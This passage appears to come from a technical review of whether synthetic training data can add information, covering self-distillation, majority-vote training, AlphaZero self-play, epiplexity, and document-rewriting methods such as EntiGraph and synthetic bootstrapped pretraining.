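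Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, repeated the process with a different kind of unchecked text. Qwen3.5-4B tried to fix real software issues, then wrote an explanation of what had gone right or wrong. The researchers trained it only on these explanations, including those of failed attempts, and never filtered them for quality. After 20 updates, it solved 49.2% of the issues in a separate test set, up from 44.2% before training. Progress in training then leveled off, which they suspect was because the explanations became repetitive.

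The model could see available test results when it wrote its explanations, so it was not relying only on what it already knew. Unchecked text can therefore contain outside information.

Light and colleagues also trained the model on individual tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts. After training, it solved one of these tasks in 1.75% of attempts and another in 3.29%. But a model with a 3.29% success rate would fail 64 times in a row about 12% of the time, so these two results are weak evidence of a new ability.

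### Averaging out errors

Unchecked answers can also help when their errors differ. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and nine independent attempts are each right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 73% of the time, or about 98% with 101 attempts. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, voting among nine lowers accuracy to about 27%.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If it receives 40% of them on average and no wrong answer receives more than 10%, it will nearly always win when there are many votes.

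All of this depends on how the errors are spread. In each row of the next table, every question has two possible answers, and a single attempt is right 60% of the time on average.

| How errors occur | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|
| Independently, with 60% accuracy on every question | 73% |
| As above, but half the time all nine attempts share one answer | 67% |
| Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 60% |
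| 90% accuracy on half of the questions, 30% on the other half | 55% |

The last two rows are closest to repeated sampling from one model. The random choices in each attempt are independent, but every attempt uses the same weights and so is subject to the same systematic errors. With enough samples, voting finds the model's most common answer to each question, whether or not it is correct. Different sources are more useful because they are less likely to share mistakes.

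A student can perform this kind of vote without anyone counting answers. In *Transcendence* (2024), researchers trained small transformers on human chess games by players up to a certain rating. The student's probabilities reflect how often players chose each move, so at a low temperature it nearly always plays the most common choice. If players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise spread their choices evenly over ten mistakes, the best move is by far the most common, and the student will play much better than any of them.

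The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 surpassed the strongest players in their data, but only at low temperatures. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not, possibly because stronger players make fewer random blunders, so more of their remaining mistakes are shared.

The paper also proves that a student can surpass a single expert whose mistakes are uniformly random. This does not conflict with the data processing inequality, because the games together contain the information about which moves are good, even though no individual game shows it clearly.

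### Training on majority votes

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on an explicit majority vote. The model answers each unlabeled question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. *TTRL* (2025) reports that the trained model can exceed the accuracy that majority voting gave the original model. This is possible because training repeats the vote as the model improves, and because what the model learns from one question can help with others.

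A popular wrong answer can also earn the reward. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question agree on one wrong value, 10% are right, and the other 60% are scattered among different mistakes. Training discourages the scattered mistakes, but also discourages the right answer and encourages the most popular wrong one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this error reinforces itself and uses outside tools to check the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, which would skip this question but would not catch a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

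*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested three rounds of training Qwen3-8B on its own majority votes. In each round, the model answered 256 math problems eight times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on solutions that agreed with the vote. They compared this with training on correct solutions from a larger model, using the same problems and about the same amount of data. The table shows the change in accuracy on 60 separate contest problems.

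| Source of training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions that match the majority | +3.3 points | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |
| Correct solutions from a larger model | +13.0 points | +14.7 points | +15.8 points |

Voting did not give a reliable gain here. In a separate test on 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, the model trained on majority votes also could no longer reliably solve 88 that it had solved before. Measurement noise would explain only about 8 such losses. Training on the model's own solutions with correct final answers also caused such losses, 106 in total, even though average accuracy rose by 5.6 points.

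The results were worse when Xu, Yan and colleagues used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, as TTRL does. In all three runs tested on the contest problems, the model collapsed into endless repetition within three rounds. During one of these collapses, the share of votes with the right answer rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and the votes became more unanimous, but the share of test answers that ran past the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. A developer who watched only the votes would have thought training was going well. A run tested on the intermediate problems behaved normally.

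### Self-distillation as regularization

A student can also outperform a teacher with the same architecture, as in the "born-again" training described in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). The teacher assigns a probability to every option, which gives the student more information than a single correct label would. Learning from these probabilities can act as regularization, making the student's predictions smoother and less sensitive to chance patterns in its data.

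Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, measured how much a generator can add to a dataset when it has learned only from that dataset. They simulated the random fluctuations of an energy difference in a molecule, trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of the simulation and used it to generate more. Estimates of the fluctuations' statistics from the generated data were as accurate as estimates from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation. The estimates from generated data stopped improving after about 4 nanoseconds, while those from real simulation kept improving as more was added.

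To explain this, they use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number θ. If p(x;θ) is the probability density of an observation x, one observation carries

𝓘(θ) = E[(∂ log p(x;θ)/∂θ)²],

and N independent observations carry N times as much. The Cramér–Rao inequality says that any unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, must have a variance of at least 1/(N𝓘(θ)).

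The generated data depend on θ only through the N real observations used to fit the generator. A version of the data processing inequality therefore applies:

𝓘_generated(θ) ≤ N𝓘(θ).

However much data the generator produces, the lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate does not change. Huang, Harris and colleagues conclude that the benefit of synthetic data must therefore come from bias. Fitting a generator smooths the data, which adds systematic error but can remove a larger amount of random error. A generator that only redrew its original observations would not provide this benefit.

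For example, halving an unbiased estimate with a variance of 1 reduces its variance to 0.25. If the true value is 1, halving introduces a bias of 0.5, so the expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.5² = 0.5, down from 1. If the true value is 3, the error rises to 2.5, so bias helps only if it moves the estimate roughly toward the true value.

Gains can also come without added bias if the original estimate did not use its data well. If data follow a normal distribution, their median is an unbiased estimate of the center, but in large samples its variance is about 57% higher than that of their mean. If one fits a normal distribution to the data and generates a very large sample from it, the median of that sample is practically the mean of the real data. Replacing the original median with this one reduces the variance by about 36% without adding bias. The benefit comes from the correct assumption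 that the data are normal. More generally, a fitted generator helps through its assumptions, which often but not always introduce bias.

Simple self-distillation also assumes that a model's least likely tokens are usually wrong. This assumption is good for program syntax, where the long tail of unlikely tokens is mostly noise, but bad for facts that the model has learned poorly. When Gemma 2 favored BMW as the maker of a Volvo bus, the right answer was among the unlikely tokens that this method cuts off.

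## Search, self-play and the information made by computation

The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, just as axioms determine their theorems. Someone who knew the rules and had unlimited computing power could work out perfect play, so by Shannon's measure a grandmaster's games would add zero bits to what they knew about it.

Nobody has enough computing power to examine every possible chess position. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of positions at about 10⁴⁷. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second. At that speed, Stockfish would need more than 10³¹ years to visit each position once. The same paper describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from the rules and random play, trained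 only on games against itself, and overtook Stockfish after four hours.

Search can also produce text that was in no training corpus. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions.

### Structure and randomness for a reader with limited time

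Finzi and colleagues define information for a reader who can only run programs that finish in time. Let X be a dataset, treated as random, and consider every program P that can generate such data, and compute the probability of any particular dataset, within T steps. A full description of the data then has two parts. The program itself takes |P| bits. Specifying the actual data takes another log₂ 1/P(x) bits, where P(x) is the probability the program gives them. The best program makes the expected total as short as possible:

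P* = argmin_P { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }.

The length of this program is the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|. The expected length of the second part is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. Epiplexity measures the structure the reader has to learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what stays unpredictable afterwards.

Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A 50-bit program that models the coin as fair needs 1,000 more bits to record the tosses, for a total of 1,050. A 60-bit program that includes the bias needs only about 469 more, for a total of about 529. If no other program did better, the epiplexity would be 60 bits and the time-bounded entropy about 469. Tosses of a fair coin have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while an endless alternation of 0 and 1 has little of either. Data with high epiplexity must contain many separate regularities,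 each of which shortens the record of the data by more bits than it adds to the program.

### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. They measure the structure a network has learned by estimating how many bits it would take to send someone the trained network. Counting the network's weights would greatly overstate that structure, because a large network can train on very little data.

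Imagine that sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each piece of training data, Z_i, using the current network's probabilities, and then both sides train on it. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. Subtracting what the data alone would have cost under the final network, P_M, leaves an estimate for the network:

|P| ≈ Σ_i [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)].

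On a plot of loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. If the data are pure noise, the loss never falls and the area is zero. If they follow a simple pattern, the loss drops almost at once and the area is small.

The estimate is rough because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not bound the difference, and because it doesn't guarantee that the implied program would run within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which a student network trains on tokens sampled from a teacher and the accumulated KL divergence between the two gives the estimate. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as the loss-curve method. The loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets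 in a similar order.

### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. One fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, and each fits in a line of code.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later. They measured the information in 100 million tokens of these later rows. Since the first row and the rule determine the later row, its Shannon entropy given the first row is zero under every rule. However, the information measured with the trained models differed greatly among the three rules.

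| Rule | Next value of a cell | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | Levels off quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbor's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbor is 1 | Makes no progress | Near the maximum | Near zero |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbor is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

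Rule 15 is easy because 48 steps shift the row 48 places and the flips cancel out. Rules 30 and 54 differ only in swapping the roles of the cell and its left neighbor, but the output of rule 30 looked like noise, while the models could keep learning about rule 54. Rows produced by rule 54 contain small patterns that travel and collide in regular ways, so a model can predict part of the outcome without following every step.

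How much structure there is to learn depends on the learner's computing budget. In a related experiment that ran rule 54 for 64 steps, some models wrote out 16 of the states, including the final one. Epiplexity at first increased with the computing budget. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step models described the data better and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these models had learned the rule itself instead of a catalog of patterns. Rule 30 may likewise appear random in large part because models are asked for the answer in one go. Finzi and colleagues show with explicit code that a transformer can in principle carry out a single step of any of these rules.

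They also prove a related result about pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a much longer string that no reasonably fast (polynomial-time) test can distinguish from true randomness. Cryptography assumes that these generators exist. For a reader limited to polynomial time, the generator raises the entropy by nearly as many bits as it adds, even though the Shannon entropy cannot exceed the length of the seed. The epiplexity of the output stays close to constant.

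Computation can create apparent randomness, which is worthless as training data. Finzi and colleagues prove a much weaker result about structure. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. The proof doesn't construct an example, and logarithmic growth is very slow. The claim that computation can create a lot of learnable structure therefore rests mainly on experiments, such as the one with rule 54, and on systems such as AlphaZero.

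### How AlphaZero turns computation into training data

AlphaZero has one neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations that explore possible continuations. Each one favors moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
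2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move. These shares form a new set of probabilities, π, and the program draws its move from them.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. The network trains on the positions from these games to predict both π and z.

The training loss is

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss is the error in predicting the result, and the second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third term regularizes the network by keeping its weights θ small.

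Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A search of 800 simulations finds that the first move loses a piece, and it tries the three moves 200, 560 and 40 times. The network then trains toward those proportions, which are 25%, 70% and 5%. In a similar position later, it gives the second move the highest probability before any search, so the 800 simulations can start from that estimate and look further ahead.

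The search improves on the network because it applies the exact rules. It can follow a line of play to checkmate and score it correctly, even if the network misjudged the starting position. Silver and colleagues add that the search averages the network's estimates over many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel. Majority voting has the same benefit, but it can settle on a common mistake, whereas the rules determine the result of every finished game. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so it still considers moves the network has come to neglect. This probably protects against the loss of rare cases that occurs in closed loops.

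AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate 44 million games of self-play. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. During training it had discovered and frequently played each of the 12 most popular human openings, though it had never seen a human game. This is good evidence that the self-play games contained real knowledge of chess.

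Finzi and colleagues ask where this knowledge came from. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, but the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters. They compare the network with minimax, a short program that would play perfectly if it had time to follow every line of play to the end. A player needs something like the network only because time is limited.

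The number of parameters overstates what a network has learned, so it does not measure epiplexity. A short program can also produce the network by repeating AlphaZero's training. The network therefore counts as a large amount of structure only for someone who lacks the compute to repeat that training.

### Geometry problems made from their solutions

AlphaZero searches for good moves in positions that come up in play. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues presented in *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (2024), makes training data without having to solve given problems. A program draws a random diagram, and a deduction engine derives whatever conclusions it can from the diagram. For each conclusion, the program then traces back which parts of the diagram the proof used.

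Suppose a diagram contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC and the midpoint M of BC. The engine uses M to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The result can be stated without M, so the program removes M from the problem and makes drawing it the first step of the proof. A student model trained on this example has to learn to suggest M from the triangle and the goal alone. Deduction engines are bad at such steps because there are infinitely many points they could add.

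Trinh and colleagues generated about 100 million geometry theorems with proofs, of which about 9 million needed an extra construction, and trained a language model on them from scratch. At test time, the model suggested constructions and a deduction engine tried to complete the proof. The engine solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone and 25 with the model. People supplied the engine's rules and chose which diagrams to draw, but the training data included no human proofs.

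### Data that are easy to make and hard to invert

Adding a midpoint to a random diagram takes no insight, but it takes insight to see that a problem needs one. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about murder mysteries. To predict the murderer's name, a reader has to work it out from the clues. The author may have picked the culprit first and then written clues to fit, so predicting the text can take reasoning that the author didn't use to write it.

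They show that if a short, fast program can undo a transformation, then for a reader with time to run that program, the transformation can raise the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy by little more than the program's length. They conclude that people who want to generate interesting data should avoid transformations with simple, efficient inverses.

They tested the idea by hiding up to five cells of a 32-cell row and training a model to predict the full row produced by four steps of rule 30. Generating the data only requires running the rule and deleting the cells. To predict the result well, the model has to infer the missing cells from the part it has already seen. With h cells hidden, its loss fell to h bits, the lowest possible value. The computation this took grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model were checking all 2^h possibilities, and the epiplexity also rose.

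In a more practical test, the researchers wrote each chess game either as its moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. Working out the board from the moves is routine, but inferring the moves from the board is hard. The board-first data had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it had a higher loss. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, the board-first model was about as good as the moves-first model at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Both versions contain the same games, so the advantage came from what the order forced the model to learn. The difference in epiplexity disappeared with small computing budgets.

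A student can learn from data that is hard to invert only if it can work out part of the inverse. Encrypted text is easy to make and hard to invert, but a student without the key learns nothing from it, just as the models learned nothing from 48 steps of rule 30.

AlphaZero's search fits this pattern only loosely, because 800 simulations per move take a lot of computation. Its game results do fit the pattern, since playing a game to the end shows who won, but predicting the winner halfway through requires an understanding of chess.

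### The objection from algorithmic information

Shannon's measure is not the only one that seems to rule out such gains. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. To produce f(x), one can run the shortest program for x and then run f, so

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant. By this measure, all of AlphaZero's games and its final network contain little more than the rules, the training program and whatever random numbers it used.

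Zenil and colleagues treat results of this kind as a limit on self-improvement. They argue that language models cannot improve themselves toward a technological singularity without building and testing explicit programs, equations or other mechanisms, a process they call symbolic model synthesis. A model that copies its own outputs has no standard for judging improvement.

They also tested 26 language-model checkpoints on sequences of digits from small programs. After 24 symbols, the median checkpoint's predictions were 36.5 bits worse than those of a simple code that ignores how complex the source is. This is evidence that these models are far from ideal at inferring programs, but the experiment didn't test whether search can produce good training data.

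Kolmogorov complexity, however, counts the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. A blog post about epiplexity, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, illustrates this with the set of all theorems that Lean accepts. A very short program could list them by trying every possible string and keeping those that pass the check, so the set has low complexity. But the program would take far too long to reach most interesting theorems. A reader with limited time does better to learn recurring lemmas and techniques, which take many more bits to describe than the program does.

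Zenil and colleagues accept much of this. They call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem" and grant that, with finite resources, search can make existing information accessible. A neural network that builds and tests explicit mechanisms would count as what they call symbolic model synthesis, even without a separate symbolic module. They also accept axioms and proof checkers as standards for improvement in formal subjects, and the rules of chess seem to qualify for the same reason. Their objection is strong against a model that trains on its own unchecked outputs but weak against AlphaZero or a search for proofs.

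The ceiling does matter for questions that the available rules and data leave open. Search cannot reveal who won last week's election, for example. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so every simulated move was legal and every finished game had the correct score. Most practical subjects have no such simulator. A program that searched with a mistaken model of medicine or economics would also work out the consequences of the mistakes, and a student trained on its output could learn them.

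### Whether more structure makes better training data

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, since the structure it measures may be irrelevant to that task. But with equal computing budgets, web text had the highest epiplexity of three datasets, ahead of chess games and small images. This fits the common experience that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random.

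*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) compared five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model on each and estimated epiplexity from the loss curves. The estimates correlated strongly with average scores on seven other tasks (r = 0.88), but with only five data points, the result is at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

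Such a score can mislead in constructed cases. Hongmin Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built one dataset with rich but irrelevant patterns and another with simpler patterns and many more clues to the test question. A general score for learned structure always ranked the first dataset higher, but in two of three runs a small model trained on the second did better on the test. The score depends almost entirely on how low the loss gets, so it would also rate a trivially repetitive dataset highly, which epiplexity would not. The experiment is therefore better evidence against general scores of this kind than against epiplexity.

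In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a larger test of automata as training data. They trained language models on 164 million tokens from two-dimensional automata, whose rules were small random neural networks, before the usual training on text. They report that this improved language modeling by up to 6% and worked better than a preliminary phase with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

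Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced most of this gain, with perplexity 5.4% lower. They then changed the random initial values of the network's token representations. The versions with and without automata both improved, but the one without improved more, which closed the gap. This suggests that the automata had mostly compensated for poor initial values.

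They also compared the two approaches with the same total amount of computation. Automata and other artificial data never beat text at reducing the loss on new text, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the model had to train on them repeatedly. When the artificial data was added to the usual training, and so used extra computation, automata helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text but no longer helped with a billion.

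The models in these experiments learned skills from the artificial data but lost them during later training on text. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training preserved the skills but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text. Stern and colleagues still think mixing may be a better way to use such data than training on it in a separate first phase.

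## Rewriting and connecting source documents

A generator can write about facts it never learned if its prompt includes a document that contains them. The document influences each token the generator picks, so it can summarize yesterday's board meeting from the minutes even though its weights contain nothing about it. A student model trained on the summary can then learn facts that were previously in neither model's weights.

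A source document provides information from outside the generator, so it raises the limit on what the student model can learn. Training on the original document raises this limit as much as training on rewritten versions, unless the generator adds knowledge of its own. Even so, students often learn much more from the rewritten versions than from the original.

Suppose a report mentions on page 2 that a ferry left at noon and on page 9 that the crossing takes three hours. For a student model that has never seen the report, the departure time is a new fact. The arrival at three o'clock is an implication, which follows from the report but isn't stated in it. Turning the departure time into a question and answer adds no fact or implication but may make the time easier to learn. The generator may also add something it made up or something it remembers from its own training, which is ordinary transfer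 from one model to another.

### The reversal curse

Language models trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" often can't infer that B is A, a failure called the reversal curse. Suppose the only training sentence about the Karsk lighthouse is "Ingrid Voll designed the Karsk lighthouse." Training on it makes the model more likely to complete "Ingrid Voll designed" with "the Karsk lighthouse", but little more likely to complete "The architect of the Karsk lighthouse was" with "Ingrid Voll", because the model was never trained to predict her name from the lighthouse's.

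Mutual information is symmetric, so by Shannon's measure a sentence linking Ingrid Voll to the Karsk lighthouse is as informative for predicting Voll from the lighthouse as for predicting the lighthouse from Voll. But if the sentence names Voll first, it trains a model only to predict the lighthouse from her name, however often it is repeated. A reworded sentence, such as "The Karsk lighthouse is the work of Ingrid Voll", trains the reverse prediction, and a generator can easily write it when the original is in its prompt.

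*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) argues that a model needs to see a fact stated in hundreds to thousands of different ways to learn it. The web provides this variety for well-known facts, but a fact in a company manual or an obscure short story may appear only once.

### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues designed a method called EntiGraph to produce the missing variety. It has two steps:

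1. A generator reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For each pair and each group of three entities, the generator reads the document again and writes about how they are related in it.

A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so generating one text about each yields 1,330 texts. Assigning a different combination each time forces the generator to cover different material, unlike repeatedly asking it for a new version of the document.

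The test used 265 articles and short books, mostly too obscure for models to know well, totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4-turbo expanded them to 455 million tokens, about 350 times as much. Llama 3 8B was then trained on the expanded text, mixed with some ordinary web text, and answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals. Each question had four options and named the article it was about.

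| Model | Help during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph | None | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieved passages | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph | Retrieved passages | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 | The relevant article | 86.1% |

Training on EntiGraph data raised Llama's score by 16.7 points, which is 80% of the 20.9 points it gained from a search system that fetched passages from the original documents during the test. The 20.9-point gain reflects what an 8-billion-parameter model could do with those passages, and GPT-4's score with the full article shows that a stronger model could get much more out of the texts. Combining the two methods worked best, but was only 2.2 points better than retrieval alone.

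Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Training on the original texts alone made Llama slightly worse. Yang, Band and colleagues suspect that heavy training on such a small, narrow collection damaged Llama's general abilities, and that the texts were not varied enough to teach it their facts.

Ordinary paraphrasing also did worse than EntiGraph. The researchers had GPT-4-turbo rewrite the articles repeatedly in easy, medium and difficult language, and accuracy improved much more slowly as the amount of text grew. They stopped at 38 million tokens, so the comparison doesn't extend to the full 455 million. Different wording alone probably doesn't explain EntiGraph's advantage. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that only 0.24% of the eight-token sequences in the EntiGraph text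 and 0.51% of those in the paraphrases also appeared in the originals. Both methods used mostly new wording, but EntiGraph also made the generator connect facts from different parts of a text.

### How connections accumulate

Yang, Band and colleagues use a simple model to explain why rearranging old information can help. The source directly relates any ordered pair of V entities with probability p = λ/V, where λ is greater than 1. A student memorizes every relation it trains on but can't combine them. If the source relates A to B and B to C, the student learns those two relations but not the one from A to C.

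Each step of data generation picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of relations from the first to the second. If there is one, the generator writes down how the first entity relates to every other entity along the chain, and the student memorizes this. After t steps, the share of all pairs that the student knows is approximately

Acc(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σ_k μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t).

Here C is the share of pairs that a chain connects. These pairs fall into groups. Group k contains a share μ(k) of them, and a_k is the chance that one step adds a given pair from that group. Pairs that lie on many chains have a high a_k, so the student learns them early.

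When V is large, C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). With λ = 2, ρ is about 0.20 and C about 63%. A source with 1,000 entities would directly relate only 0.2% of the pairs, but chains would connect about 63%. The generator could not connect the remaining pairs however much text it wrote.

A mixture of fast and slow groups can produce logarithmic growth. Take three groups of equal size, whose pairs have a 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 chance, respectively, of being added at each step. The student has learned 25% of the connected pairs after 10 steps, 58% after 100 and 88% after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in steps adds about 30 percentage points. Growth is linear at first, which is faster than logarithmic, and it levels off at the end.

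The formula fits EntiGraph's measured accuracy closely, but it is flexible enough to fit many smooth curves, and the data don't yet show the final plateau. The model also assumes that the generator never makes a mistake and that any chain of relations leads to a valid conclusion. It mainly shows how a student can keep improving by training on text that contains no information beyond the source.

### Whether GPT-4 supplied the gains

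Llama 3 8B scored 56.2% after training, higher than the 51.3% GPT-4-turbo scored without the articles, which suggests that Llama learned a lot from them. But GPT-4-turbo is far stronger than Llama, so some of the gain could still have come from GPT-4-turbo's background knowledge or better reasoning about the articles.

Yang repeated the experiment using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is close to the student in ability, to generate 334 million tokens. Accuracy was lower than with the same amount of text from GPT-4-turbo, but it grew at the same rate and still ended above GPT-4's score without the articles. EntiGraph also beat paraphrasing when this weaker model wrote both. A stronger generator therefore helps, but the method doesn't depend on one. Unlike the student, the weaker generator had received extra training in following instructions, so this was not quite a model teaching itself.

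The method also worked on a smaller, more technical collection, the transcripts of 15 online lectures (124,000 tokens in total). Accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.3% to 53.9%.

### Learning the links between documents

EntiGraph connects facts within a document, while *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses connections between documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements its method. Ordinary pretraining makes little use of these connections because it treats every document as a separate example.

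The method (SBP) starts with a model already trained on a fixed collection of documents. A search finds pairs of similar documents in the collection, and the model trains to write the second document of each pair when given the first. It then receives random documents from the collection and writes a related one for each. Finally, a new model trains from scratch on the real and synthetic documents together.

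Yang, Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit with a hidden concept c that two related documents share:

P(d₂|d₁) = ∫ P(d₂|c) P(c|d₁) dc.

To write d₂ well, the model has to infer from d₁ what the two documents have in common. The researchers had another language model name the shared concept in several examples. In one, it named the causes of swollen eyes as the concept shared by a set of personal stories and a medical guide. This is weak evidence that the first model infers such concepts, since a language model could probably name a common topic for any two similar documents.

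The main comparison was with a model that trained on the same real documents 20 times. A third model trained on far more real text. All three processed the same number of training tokens, but this count excludes the computation used to train the document writer and generate its output. The table shows average accuracy on six question-answering tests. The results for the larger model come from Yang's thesis.

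| Model and training tokens | Repeated real data | Gain from SBP | Gain from more real data | SBP's share of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 48% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | 58% |

The model with more real data had 20 times as much unique text in the first row and about 10 times as much in the other two.

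SBP helped less with predicting ordinary web text. In the second row's experiment, it lowered perplexity by 0.02, compared with 0.12 for more real data. For the larger model, the reductions were 0.06 and 0.21. The synthetic documents gave about half the benefit of more real text on the question-answering tests, but a much smaller share on prediction.

No stronger model wrote any of the synthetic text, and a small outside model was used only to help pair similar documents. Nearly all of SBP's gain must therefore come from making better use of the same collection, so it is one of the cleaner demonstrations that synthetic data can help without new facts.

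### Rewriting the web for pretraining

Developers can also rewrite ordinary web pages on a large scale. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens each. They compared unfiltered web text with three kinds of text from a 7-billion-parameter generator: web pages rewritten in a clear, encyclopedia-like style, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

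With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss on separate test texts with 5 to 10 times less training than web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text. Training on the textbooks alone was clearly worse. The textbooks worked better as one third of the mixture than as two thirds, and at one third they beat pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues note that the poor results with textbooks resemble what research on model collapse predicts, while the results with rewritten pages do not.

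This difference makes sense if documents are the main source of facts. A model that rewrites a page can use the facts on it, but a model that generates a textbook from a topic has to rely on what it learned in training.

The best share of rewritten text was about 30% in the larger runs. This figure is approximate because the finer search tried 20% and 50% but nothing in between. For textbooks, however, the best share was often below 5% in small runs. In the SBP experiments, the researchers chose 37.5% synthetic text for the run with 200 billion tokens. For the trillion-token runs, they chose 12.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for the 6-billion-parameter model.

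Data generated by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked better for training than data from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one and was worse at producing the encyclopedia-like style. Kang and colleagues measured only how well the trained models predicted text, so their results don't show whether the models became better at answering questions or reasoning. Filtered web text would also have been a stronger baseline than raw web text.

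*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) measured question answering in models trained on BeyondWeb, a dataset of web documents rewritten in many formats and styles. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture with 40% synthetic text needed 7.7 times less training to match the accuracy of a model trained on ordinary web text. It needed 2.7 times less training than a model trained with Nemotron-Synth, a strong public dataset of rewritten text.

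DatologyAI sells the data-curation platform behind BeyondWeb, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The 7.7 figure also combines the effects of rewriting and document selection, because BeyondWeb started from carefully selected documents, while the ordinary web text had received little filtering.

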